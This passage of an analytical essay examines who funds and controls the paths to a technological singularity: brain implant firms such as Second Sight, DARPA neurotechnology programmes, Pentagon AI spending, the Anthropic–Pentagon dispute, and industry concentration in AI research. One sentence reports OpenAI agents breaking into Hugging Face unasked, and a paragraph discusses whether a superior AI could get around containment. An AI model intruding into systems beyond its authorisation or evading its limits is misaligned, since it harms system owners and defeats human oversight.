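Other companies avoid hospitals altogether. Neurable, in Boston, raised $35 million in December 2025 to put its technology into everyday consumer devices (Goulart, 2025, *Neurable Raises $35M to Expand Everyday Brain-Computer Interface Technology*). A headset is easier to sell because it needs no surgeon or insurer, but its connection to the brain is much weaker because the skull dampens the brain's signals. According to Reporter.gr, devices worn on the scalp are not yet sensitive enough to turn thoughts into reliable commands.

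BCI SONICS (2026), a company in Shanghai, shows how approval can turn a broad ambition into a medical product. It has raised nearly $42 million for ultrasound devices that work without implants. It eventually wants a system that reads brain activity, interprets it with AI and adjusts its stimulation in response, but it hopes to start by treating pain caused by nervous system damage. It is preparing its device for China's strictest class of medical approval.

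A company can fund the early stages of an enhancement by treating an illness, so one whose first product is medical may still intend to build an enhancement. But it could run out of money before it reaches the second product. Second Sight won regulatory approval and insurance coverage for its eye implants and still failed, when hundreds of people had them.

### The people with Second Sight's implants

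The Argus II connected a machine to the nervous system through the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced the picture to 60 points. The glasses sent this pattern by radio to 60 electrodes in the eye, and the signals travelled up the optic nerve to the brain. Users saw rough shapes in black, white and grey. Terry Byland, who had one of the company's implants in each eye, could make out people's movements and the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing.

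European regulators approved the device in 2011, two years before the FDA. Second Sight hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years, but Powell and Zhou count 350 after nearly a decade. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* puts the final number at about 400. Investors and public bodies put nearly $300 million into the company, which took in about $32 million in revenue. With 350 patients, that is about $860,000 in funding and $91,000 in revenue per patient.

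In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to its users that it would stop making the Argus II and concentrate on Orion, an implant placed on the brain. The letter promised that support would continue unchanged for years, according to *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022). The company ran out of money in March 2020. It laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees, as Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports, and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves.

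The company did not tell users about the layoffs. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant the year before and was expecting a software upgrade, learned of them when he phoned his therapist. Later, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan for a possible brain tumour would be safe with the implant. When another user's processor broke in November 2020, he had to appeal to the public to find a refurbished one.

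Byland's implants were still working in 2022, but he knew that nobody could repair them. Second Sight had a limited stock of spare glasses and processors, but told users this only after Strickland and Harris began asking questions. The part inside the eye could not be replaced. A user whose implant failed could leave it in and risk medical problems, or have it surgically removed.

Second Sight merged in 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, which makes implants that release drugs. Its chief executive, Adam Mendelsohn, told the BBC, in *Bionic eyes*, that he intended to prioritize the users' problems after the merger. In an interview quoted by Fierce Biotech, he also said that Second Sight's past was "simply not relevant to the new future". The merged company put Orion into a subsidiary, Cortigent, and planned to make it independent in 2025, but the separation was delayed.

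The brain implant did better than the company's finances. *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (Koff, 2026) describes six blind people who received the Orion implant in 2018 and 2019. Surgeons later removed four of the implants, but after six years of follow-up fewer than 4 per cent of the electrodes had failed. The users located objects and detected movement better when the device was on.

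Bad management was only part of the reason Second Sight failed. Koff lists several other developers of retinal implants that struggled with long development times, high costs and uncertain insurance payments. One of them, Pixium Vision, lost its implant to Science Corporation, which went on to raise $630 million in 2026. A technology can therefore survive its first company's failure if a new investor thinks it will sell. This improves the prospects for merging humans with machines over several decades, but it doesn't help people who can't get replacement parts for their implants now.

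In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what a company owes people when its device becomes part of them. In Doerr's experience, the "lifetime support" promised to disabled people lasted only as long as the company did. Governments could require implant makers to set aside money for repairs and to deposit their designs with someone who could take over. Both rules would protect users but make implants more expensive to develop.

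People would have much more to lose in the merger that Kurzweil forecasts. A blind person who loses an Argus II goes back to the life she had before the operation, but someone whose intelligence had become mostly machine could lose most of her mind if a company went bankrupt or decided that another product would make more money.

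## What armed forces pay for

An armed force doesn't have to sell what it develops, so it can pay for brain research whose cost no company would expect to recover. *The Intelligent Universe*, an article in Maisonneuve, reports a complaint that people who forecast a singularity ignore the interests of the military-industrial complex. Those interests could either hasten or delay a singularity.

The argument that military money hinders a merger runs as follows:

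1. Armed forces pay for narrow, secret and reversible capabilities that suit particular missions.
2. A general merger needs technology that does many things, that outsiders can improve and that people keep for life.
3. Military money is large enough to decide what researchers work on.
4. So military money pulls researchers away from a general merger.

The opposite argument says that military money drives the merger:

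1. A merger needs decades of risky research before anyone has a product to sell.
2. Armed forces will pay for that research, because they can tolerate failure and fear falling behind a rival.
3. Civilians then take over the results and develop them further.
4. So military money brings a merger closer.

DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, funded its first project on links between brains and computers in 1974. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a 2023 survey, counts at least 40 neurotechnology programmes in the previous 24 years. One tried to repair soldiers' memories with implants, and another to give healthy soldiers a headset.

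### The memory implant

DARPA announced Restoring Active Memory (RAM) in November 2013. More than 270,000 American service members had been diagnosed with traumatic brain injury since 2000, according to DARPA's *RAM*, and such injuries often damage memory. The agency wanted a wireless implant that would help an injured brain form and recall memories.

The Washington Times (2014) reported the main RAM awards, which covered four years. The University of Pennsylvania would get up to $22.5 million, the University of California, Los Angeles, up to $15 million, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $2.5 million to build a device for the Los Angeles team. These awards total at most $40 million. RAM also supported researchers at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest, who had already received about $15 million from DARPA to test a memory device in rats and primates.

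The Southern California and Wake Forest device gave the clearest result. It recorded neurons firing in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, and then stimulated the hippocampus to strengthen the pattern. Patients saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. With stimulation they did 37 per cent better than their baseline, so someone who had been getting 60 answers in 100 right would get about 82. ExecutiveGov's *Researchers Demo Short-Term Memory Restoration Tech Under DARPA Program* also reports the 37 per cent improvement.

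That is a large effect, but on a narrow task. The researchers eventually tested the device in more than 40 people with epilepsy, rather than the brain-injured soldiers DARPA wanted to help. The electrodes were a standard temporary type that surgeons remove after two weeks.

DARPA's support then ended. A line in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) that matches RAM by description shows $7.8 million for fiscal 2018 and nothing afterwards. "Once the tech matures, DARPA leaves," one of the Southern California engineers told Codon. Pennsylvania researchers founded Nia Therapeutics to treat memory loss. Another company, Kernel, licensed part of the Southern California technology but dropped it after about a year.

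DARPA funded RAM to repair memory. Elon Musk funded work beyond that, giving the Southern California group $1 million for human trials and for a later device to improve memory in healthy adults. Nobody has commercialised the device. DARPA didn't stop anyone from turning a memory implant into an enhancement, and its researchers published at least 43 papers that others could use, but the project lacked a sponsor for the next stage.

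### The headset for healthy soldiers

Brain surgery is hard to justify for a healthy soldier. *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* calls implanted electrodes "fundamentally incompatible" with use by able-bodied fighters, although earlier DARPA volunteers had used them to control a prosthetic arm and fly a simulated aircraft. In March 2018 DARPA announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3), which was to give able-bodied service members a two-way link to the brain without surgery.

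According to DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, each device was to read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. Soldiers might use it to control swarms of drones or defend computer networks. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) reports that the programme manager, Al Emondi, expected soldiers to wear a headset and "put the tool aside when the mission is complete".

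Six organisations led the teams: Battelle, Carnegie Mellon University, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center, Rice University and Teledyne. Four worked on devices that stay entirely outside the body. Battelle and Rice could also put tiny particles into the brain, as long as this did not require surgery. Only teams that succeeded in one phase would move on to the next. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* describes a second phase of 18 months for tests on animals and a third for tests on people.

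Codon puts N3's budget at $125 million or more. Brody reports in *Battelle Awarded Contract by DARPA to Develop Non-Surgical Neurotech* that Battelle's contract was worth $20 million over four years, but only $2 million was certain at the start. Six contracts of that size would total $120 million.

Rice University's *Wireless activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second* (2022) describes an experiment on fruit flies. The team altered the flies' genes so that certain neurons would respond to heat, then injected magnetic nanoparticles. When the researchers changed a magnetic field around the enclosure, the particles warmed up, the neurons fired and the flies spread their wings, all in about half a second. This was some fifty times faster than the best earlier method of its kind, but still ten times slower than N3's target.

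Battelle's team avoided changing genes. Its nanoparticles have a core that changes shape in a magnetic field and squeezes the shell around it, producing an electric field that can make a neuron fire. *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* (Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a researcher from one of Battelle's partner companies, explains why this is difficult. The particle has to sit within about a nanometre of the neuron's membrane, because charged atoms in the surrounding fluid cancel its field beyond that distance. In the paper's example, one particle produces about 5,000 volts per centimetre, while the membrane's own field is about 140,000. One particle therefore changes the membrane's field by less than 4 per cent, so many must act together. Experimenters have made neurons fire this way in dishes and in rodents. Using the particles to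 record from the brain "remains largely theoretical".

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory looked for a new signal to record and found that brain tissue moves by tens of nanometres when neurons fire. They built a laser system sensitive enough to detect this movement. Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* describes this as one of two challenges. The other was to detect the signal through a person's scalp and skull.

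DARPA has since made progress on that other challenge. *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026) says that work the agency recently funded used an optical fibre on the scalp to detect a small group of neurons firing in the human cortex. The method resembles the Johns Hopkins one, although the notice doesn't mention N3. DARPA says that current experimental models have only one sensor channel and produce more data than ordinary computers can handle quickly.

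Teams in DARPA's new Firefox programme will spend 36 months trying to read several brain regions at once and process the data fast enough. DARPA doesn't expect them to experiment on animals or people. If work starts in 2027, the programme will end in 2030, twelve years after DARPA announced N3. It will produce components for a headset, but someone else will have to build the headset itself.

These results fall far short of some expectations. In 2021 *Projections and the Potential Societal Impact of the Future of Neurotechnologies* predicted that portable, non-surgical devices would "soon" record from 50,000 to 100,000 neurons at once, and cited N3 as evidence that this was feasible. N3 has ended, and the three teams' published work describes no headset that meets the program's 16-channel target.

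### Is military money narrow, secret and large?

N3's narrow purpose and Emondi's wish for a device that soldiers could take off do little to weaken the prospects of a merger. Hospitals and insurers pay for implants that treat sick people, but most soldiers are healthy. DARPA therefore had a reason to look for a link to the brain that healthy people would accept, which the merger route has lacked. In the survey by El-Osta and colleagues, far more people were open to enhancement without surgery than with it. Office workers could adopt a headset developed for soldiers, and they would not have to take it off.

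Secrecy is only a partial obstacle to studying DARPA's projects. Codon found that the past DARPA projects weren't classified, and it collected nearly 150 research papers from some of them. Researchers do need DARPA's permission before they talk to journalists. The agency also rarely updates its project pages, but it said this was because its staff were too busy. A survey of public records can't rule out classified programmes.

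The claim that military money is large enough to steer the field is less plausible than it once was. Codon estimates that DARPA has given out more than $1 billion for neurotechnology, an average of at least $42 million a year over 24 years. Investors put more than $1.4 billion into brain-computer interface companies in 2026 alone. Even if DARPA's real total were three times the estimate, its yearly average would be less than half of the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 funding.

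Early on, though, DARPA had few competitors. A programme it started in 1999 supported three teams that used signals from monkeys' brains to control movement or a cursor. The implants that patients use today descend from that kind of work. Codon quotes an estimate that DARPA has directly or indirectly funded half of the American companies that make invasive neural interfaces. One is Paradromics, which won a share of the $65 million programme described in Discover's *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Meld Mind and Machine*. In November 2025 the company got permission to test its implant in people who have lost their speech. Without DARPA's money, there would probably be fewer implants for private investors to back.

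The argument that military money drives the merger is right about risk but less convincing about what happens afterwards. Codon finds that almost none of DARPA's neurotechnology projects has led to anything soldiers or veterans widely use. DARPA's long-term support also depends on a few people. Eight programme managers led most of the programmes, and managers usually stay for about five years. N3 and Firefox have nearly the same goal only because someone at the agency decided to start again.

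### Fear of falling behind

The British and German defence ministries published a joint study, *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, in May 2021. The study treats the human body as a "platform", a word soldiers normally use for ships, vehicles and aircraft. It argues that the side that best combines people and machines will win future wars, and that advanced machines alone will not be enough. It expects wearable sensors and exoskeletons to be useful fairly soon, and gene editing and brain interfaces to take longer.

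The study also warns that rivals may have fewer scruples, and that defence ministries can't wait for others to settle the ethics. The study is clear evidence that military planners think about permanent changes to soldiers' bodies as well as removable equipment. It is weaker evidence about spending, because it explores what might happen and commits neither government to buying anything.

American officials worry about China more than any other rival, but they have published little evidence about its military programmes. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote without giving details that China had tested people in its armed forces in the hope of creating biologically enhanced soldiers. A year later the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included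 "purported brain-control weaponry". The department didn't say what the weapons were or whether they worked.

In 2025 China's industry ministry and six other government bodies published a plan for civilian brain-computer interfaces. It aims for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and internationally competitive companies by 2030, and covers devices with and without implants for hospitals, industry and consumers. Chinese military researchers could use this work, as American ones could use Neuralink's. But no public evidence shows that the Chinese army has a programme to merge soldiers with machines, or how much one would cost.

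Governments can start an arms race without good evidence, because they act on what they fear. But fear of China hasn't yet led to large military budgets for brain interfaces. DARPA's N3 program, for example, cost about as much as one modern fighter aircraft.

### Drones and AI get far more

The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the first year they had their own budget line. More than two-thirds of this was for aerial drones. Codon estimates that N3 cost less than 1 per cent of the $13.4 billion over all its years. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, since much of the Pentagon's request is for finished equipment and N3 was research.

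AI software has its own, smaller budget, about $1.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 request. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Each ceiling exceeds the known cost of N3. DARPA shows the same preference. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster 'critical' defense technologies* puts the agency's AI budget in an earlier year at $414 million, more than twenty times what the agency requested for fiscal 2020 under the budget line that matches N3.

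If speed wins conflicts, an army gains more by leaving people out than by giving them a faster link to machines. Emondi justified N3 by saying that drones, AI and cyber attacks might make conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology. A headset would help commanders keep up by shortening the path to the machine, but it would not shorten the time they spend thinking. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much of that time goes on seeing the light and deciding to move.

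Rules can keep people involved in decisions to use force. US policy, for example, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such decisions. As long as that requirement holds, armed forces have some reason to want better links between people and machines, though an ordinary screen may be good enough. If governments relax such rules, they remove one of the best military reasons to pay for a merger, and the money will help the machine-only route to a singularity instead.

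### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly over how much judgement to leave to people. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

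Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

The dispute shows that the Pentagon's money matters little to a frontier developer. The contract was worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic put its annual revenue at about $14 billion that month, so losing the contract would cost it less than 2 per cent of a year's sales. A university laboratory that depends on DARPA grants could hardly refuse its sponsor. The government had to use its legal powers instead, which threatened Anthropic's business with every company that supplies the military. Because OpenAI was willing to step in, Anthropic's refusal limited the use of its own models but did not leave the Pentagon short of AI.

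### What happened to the ARPANET

People who think military money drives general technologies usually point to the internet. Its ancestor, the ARPANET, was a project of DARPA, then called ARPA. In October 1969 the network connected a computer in Los Angeles to one at the Stanford Research Institute. ARPA was paying for expensive computers at universities around the country and wanted researchers to share them. It did not build the network to survive a nuclear war, as is often said, although a separate study of communications after a nuclear attack had developed some of the same ideas.

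Users soon came to prefer email to sharing computers. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at one of ARPA's contractors, wrote a program that sent messages between machines, though nobody had asked him to. Within two years, email made up about three-quarters of the traffic.

The armed forces moved their sites from the ARPANET to a separate network in 1983. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, built a faster network for universities a few years later, and the ARPANET closed in 1990. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web at CERN, a European physics laboratory, and commercial companies took over the main American network in 1995. A military agency had paid for the early network, but by 1995 students, physicists and businesses had decided how the internet would be used.

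This history counts against the argument that military sponsorship limits a technology to narrow uses. It also suggests that a sponsor's plans are a poor guide to a technology's future, since nobody at ARPA in 1969 was trying to build online shops. A headset designed for drone pilots could likewise find a use that neither DARPA nor Kurzweil has thought of.

Civilians could take over the ARPANET because it already worked, any programmer with an account could write a new use for it, and the National Science Foundation was ready to take over networking when the military lost interest. Brain interfaces don't yet have those advantages. A patient can't safely experiment with her own electrodes, and the headset so far consists of a single optical fibre. When DARPA stopped paying for the memory implant, no civilian agency took it over, and the company that licensed part of it gave up after a year.

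## Control of research by a small number of people

Companies own the most capable AI models and the leading brain implants, and they share much less with outsiders than ARPA did with its network. Critics often complain that a small, rich group controls the whole project, which can mean three different things:

- A few people choose what researchers work on.
- A few people will receive the benefits.
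- The idea of a singularity helps a few people justify their power.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a few ARPA officials chose to fund the ARPANET, but billions of people now use the internet that grew out of it. A forecast can also serve the interests of powerful people and still be correct.

### Who does AI research?

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of AI research in a 2023 article in Science. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a page from Thompson's institute, lists the three ingredients that companies increasingly dominate: computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. The article gives these figures:

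| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences, alone or with universities | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Companies had much more control over the largest models than over AI research as a whole, since 62 per cent of the conference papers in 2020 had no company author. But university researchers were short of hardware. Canada's public computing service could supply only a fifth of the graphics chips that academics asked for, and in 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

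In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. Ahmed and his colleagues argue that AI has no such division, because the models that companies sell often also advance basic research. A company that dominates applied work can therefore influence basic research too. Some abilities also appear only in very large models, so academics can't study them unless they can afford such a model or a company gives them access.

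Companies still produce the large majority of leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them on their own, and universities produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Researchers at Epoch AI select these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list doesn't include every model released.

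Industry can dominate research without two or three companies controlling it. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. If share is measured by number of models, the total for the twenty organisations in Stanford's 2025 list is about 1,000, the same as for ten firms of equal size. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. Counting models is a crude substitute for market share, because it gives a minor model as much weight as a major one, but there is clearly more than one serious competitor. Quartz reports from the same index that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points.

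The supply of chips is far more concentrated. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which alone would add more than 3,600 to the same measure. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

Some trends work against this concentration. According to a summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went to universities instead of companies. Developers also released many of the notable models of 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. But they withheld the training code for 80 of the year's 95 notable models, so outsiders could use many of the open-weight models but not reproduce them.

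Control of the merger route is also concentrated, since five companies received four-fifths of recent investment in brain-computer interfaces. Elon Musk and Sam Altman each have a stake in both routes. Musk controls an AI developer and Neuralink, and Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs.

### Does industry narrow the research?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether companies make AI research less varied. They used software to identify the topics of AI papers in a large online archive and found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years. Papers involving companies covered less diverse topics than university papers but had more influence, with about twice as many citations according to a figure in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023).

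Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), especially methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses in fields such as health.

Klinger and colleagues give several reasons why a field might settle on one method too early. Engineers build chips and software for the popular method, which then attracts more researchers. Someone who continues to work on an unpopular method protects the whole field in case the popular one fails, but gets little of the reward. One of their examples is nuclear power, where early military demand led the industry to adopt a type of reactor that was less suitable for civilian use.

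Their study doesn't show that concentrating on deep learning was a mistake. They describe how a flawed technology can gain momentum while researchers explore fewer alternatives, and how people may later regret it, but they did not study whether that regret followed. They published their revised results in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and AI systems based on deep learning have improved enormously since then. The narrow focus may well have helped the machine route. It is also hard to tell how much companies steered the field towards deep learning and how much they adopted it because it worked.

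A narrow focus would matter more if neural networks stopped improving, because researchers would then need other methods that few people might know well. Deep learning was once such a method. Its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, and a few researchers kept working on it until the hardware and data of the 2010s allowed it to succeed. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that having the best models in a few hands could also weaken competition in research itself.

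### "But which of us?"

Ray Kurzweil is much less worried about who controls AI. He expects it to be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and to reflect our values "because it will be us". He thinks an "open free-market system" is the best way to achieve this, and he opposes "secretive government programs" to control AI. Hibbard quotes these passages in his 2005 review and asks, "But which of us?" He answers that it will be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else "later if they allow it".

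Hibbard points out that, by Kurzweil's reasoning, nuclear weapons already reflect our values and need no regulation, because people build and control them. Hibbard is sure that even Kurzweil wouldn't have preferred an open market in them.

This reply is strong because Kurzweil uses "us" to mean both the people who own the technology and humanity as a whole. If an implant reflects its owner's values, a thousand implants reflect the values of a thousand owners. A market also gives more weight to customers with more money, so one person with $1 million to spend counts as much as a thousand people with $1,000 each.

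The falling prices Kurzweil predicts would let more people buy the technology but wouldn't give them much say in its design. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without choosing how companies train them. These users have some influence because they can switch to a competitor, but someone whose intelligence depended on an implant would find it much harder to switch.

Hibbard expects unregulated AI to amplify existing competition between people. Differences in intelligence between humans could become larger than the difference between humans and their pets, while the most intelligent people kept all their competitive instincts. They might treat less intelligent people with affection, as many owners treat their pets, but give them no say in decisions. Hibbard wants the public to know about this possibility and decide whether to accept it before it happens.

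All this assumes that the owners can control what they build. Kurzweil doubts that any purely technical measure could contain a dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around it. If he is right, the rich might lose control along with everyone else. Hibbard thinks designers could create an AI whose goals give it no reason to get around its limits. That would be safer, but it would make his question more urgent, because someone would have to choose those goals.

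The political theorist Langdon Winner (2002), in *Are Humans Obsolete?*, criticises writers who look forward to a "posthuman" future. He writes that from the seventeenth century to the end of the twentieth, mainstream authors expected science to benefit all of humanity, not just powerful elites. Descartes thought that concealing his discoveries in physics would be a sin against his duty to promote the general good. It is less clear who would benefit if people are supposed to give way to superior successors, because present-day humans would fund research that might mainly benefit beings of another kind.

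Winner's chapter on these advocates, *Resistance Is Futile* (2004), takes its title from the slogan of the Borg, Star Trek villains who forcibly absorb people into a collective of half-machine beings. The title suits his subject because a forecaster who calls the merger inevitable has no need to ask whether people agree to it. However, Winner's criticism is about whether people should want a posthuman future, and such a future could still happen even if it benefits the wrong people.

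Thomas (2017), in *Super-intelligence and eternal life*, expects market competition to decide who benefits. If some students take pills that improve their results, others may feel they have to do the same. With more powerful enhancements, people who refused could lose their place in the economy. He fears that a small elite could end up with almost all the wealth and the best technology, while everyone else depends on its goodwill.

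But Thomas also quotes the sociologist Saskia Sassen, who describes today's "oppressor" as a mixture of people, networks and machines with "no obvious centre". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few people decide what research is done. If competition also leaves executives little choice, an elite could receive most of the benefits without anyone being in charge.

### Davis on corporate sovereignty

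Andrew Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, thinks that executives have a goal of their own. He argues that people always develop technologies for human purposes, and that companies' purpose in pursuing general AI, which would match the human brain's ability to build new skills from old information, is the singularity. He defines this as the total merger of human biology and consciousness with machines. He sees it as a desire for immortality that guides the whole effort, while companies talk publicly about efficiency and freedom.

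Davis then argues that AI is a means to what he calls "corporate sovereignty", in which companies become the highest authority over how people live. The law already treats a corporation as a person that can outlive all its members. Davis draws on the scholar Joshua Barkan's point that corporations receive the rights of citizens without the responsibilities. Technology companies run the platforms people need for work, friendship and politics, and AI gives these companies more money and control over information. If executives could merge with their companies' machines, they would never have to pass their wealth and power to the next generation.

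His account of people's dependence on platforms is plausible, and it would hold even if executives had normal lifespans. The executives' motive is harder to prove. Google did found Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013, and Kurzweil openly hopes to live indefinitely. But profit is enough to explain why companies build AI that customers will pay for. If executives mainly wanted to live forever inside machines, they would probably spend much more on connecting brains to computers, but far more money goes into AI.

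Davis's evidence that companies want to escape governments is also weak. He cites floating settlements, privately owned city-states and Google's barges, which he says could stay in international waters for a couple of years. Google said it was considering using a barge to show visitors new technology, and abandoned the project in 2014. None of these ideas has produced a corporate nation.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon only partly supports him. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, but then had to ask a court for protection, which a sovereign wouldn't need to do.

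### Davis's claims about what AI could not do

Davis also wrote that AI systems were narrow, meaning each could do only the kind of task it was built for. He said they did not understand language, could not work without human operation or intervention, and could not organise new abilities beyond their programming. These claims were common in 2021, but several are now out of date.

A single model can now translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about chemistry. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* repeats Stanford's finding that several leading models match or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science. People still argue about whether this counts as understanding. The claim that AI cannot act without human intervention is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

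Davis had better support for his claim that no system improved itself entirely without human help. That is still true, although AI now does part of the work. There is also still no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious.

Davis compared futurists to Harold Camping, a preacher who predicted that the world would end in May 2011 and then moved the date to October. The comparison is fair to early forecasters who expected machines to match human intelligence by the 1960s and kept postponing the date, but less fair to Kurzweil, who has kept to 2045 since 2005.

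More capable AI strengthens Davis's argument about power. A company gains little authority from a program that plays chess, but it could gain a great deal from one that does much of a country's office work. The same progress makes his essay poor evidence that the singularity is implausible. Davis called the singularity "a possibility, not a probability".

### The TESCREAL thesis

A 2020 essay in Current Affairs argued that worry about the singularity draws attention away from the harm machine learning already does, such as median pay of $2.75 an hour for workers who label data and search results that demean black women. According to the essay, people who discuss the singularity leave "technocratic capitalism" untouched. It also argued that Nick Bostrom's imagined AI, which would destroy the world to make as many paperclips as possible, is a better description of companies that put profit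 above everything else than of machines.

The essay also cited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as an expert who considered superintelligence a minimal concern. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about it. The essay's criticism of companies doesn't depend on his opinion, but its suggestion that only outsiders and enthusiasts take superintelligence seriously is no longer true.

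The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a group of overlapping movements. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, which wants to improve people through technology;
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, which expects and welcomes a singularity;
- cosmism, which hopes that intelligence will spread through space;
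- rationalism, in the sense of a modern community that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism, which looks for the most effective ways to do good; and
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, contempt for disabled people and other attitudes from that movement remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say these people create systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, then talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

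*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, examines how AGI became a dominant goal in AI research. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. If companies followed that advice, it would seriously hinder the machine route.

Critics object that the acronym TESCREAL groups together people who have little in common. Ozy Brennan wrote in Asterisk, a magazine connected with effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one "monolithic" movement and that Torres takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory about beliefs that contradict one another. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it "highly polemical"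 and said it ignores many strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is reading it.

Some of these movements share members and ideas. Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association and later did much to spread concern about superintelligence. But a movement's origins don't show what its members believe now, or whether they are right. People in these circles also want very different things. Gebru and Torres argue that enthusiasts and pessimists both use imagined utopias and disasters to justify unlimited AI development. This can't be true of people such as Eli Lifland, who fears superintelligence and wants governments to pause the research.

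Even if the thesis were right about everyone's motives, that would not make a singularity less likely, because an idea that persuades rich people to fund AI makes someone more likely to build it.

### Does concentration make a singularity less likely?

Turning control by a few people into an objection to the singularity takes four steps:

1. A few people decide what researchers work on.
2. They choose projects that increase their own wealth or power.
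3. Such projects will not lead to a singularity.
4. So there will be no singularity.

The evidence for the first step is strong for the largest models and weaker for research as a whole. The second step is believable as a general tendency. The third is the main problem, and the critics give little support for it. Davis thinks the powerful want a singularity, while Hibbard and Thomas think competition will drive them to enhance themselves. If they are right, control by a few people makes the technology more likely, though it may also be a reason to fear it.

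Concentration also has practical advantages. Suppose only one of ten possible methods for building a superhuman intelligence works, and nobody knows which. Funders have $20 billion in total, and a proper test of one method costs $10 billion. Two companies with half the money each can test two methods between them and have a 20 per cent chance of finding the right one, while a hundred groups with $200 million each can't test any.

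If a test costs $200 million instead, the hundred groups can try all ten methods and find the one that works, provided at least one group chooses each method. If the two companies both stick to the same method, they have a 10 per cent chance of success, however much they spend on it.

Training the largest AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and developers broadly agree on the method. Brain interface research is cheaper, since DARPA could fund a team for about $20 million, and researchers still disagree about whether to use electrodes, ultrasound, light or magnetic particles. Concentrating control of research is therefore likely to help AI development more than efforts to merge humans with machines.

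The companies with the most money and computing power are putting both into machines, and their researchers have tended to neglect health, the field that produces most brain implants. This is a good reason to think that control by a few people will redirect a singularity away from a merger of humans with machines. But the evidence doesn't show that a merger would otherwise have happened. Thousands of small investors with the same money might not have funded implants either.

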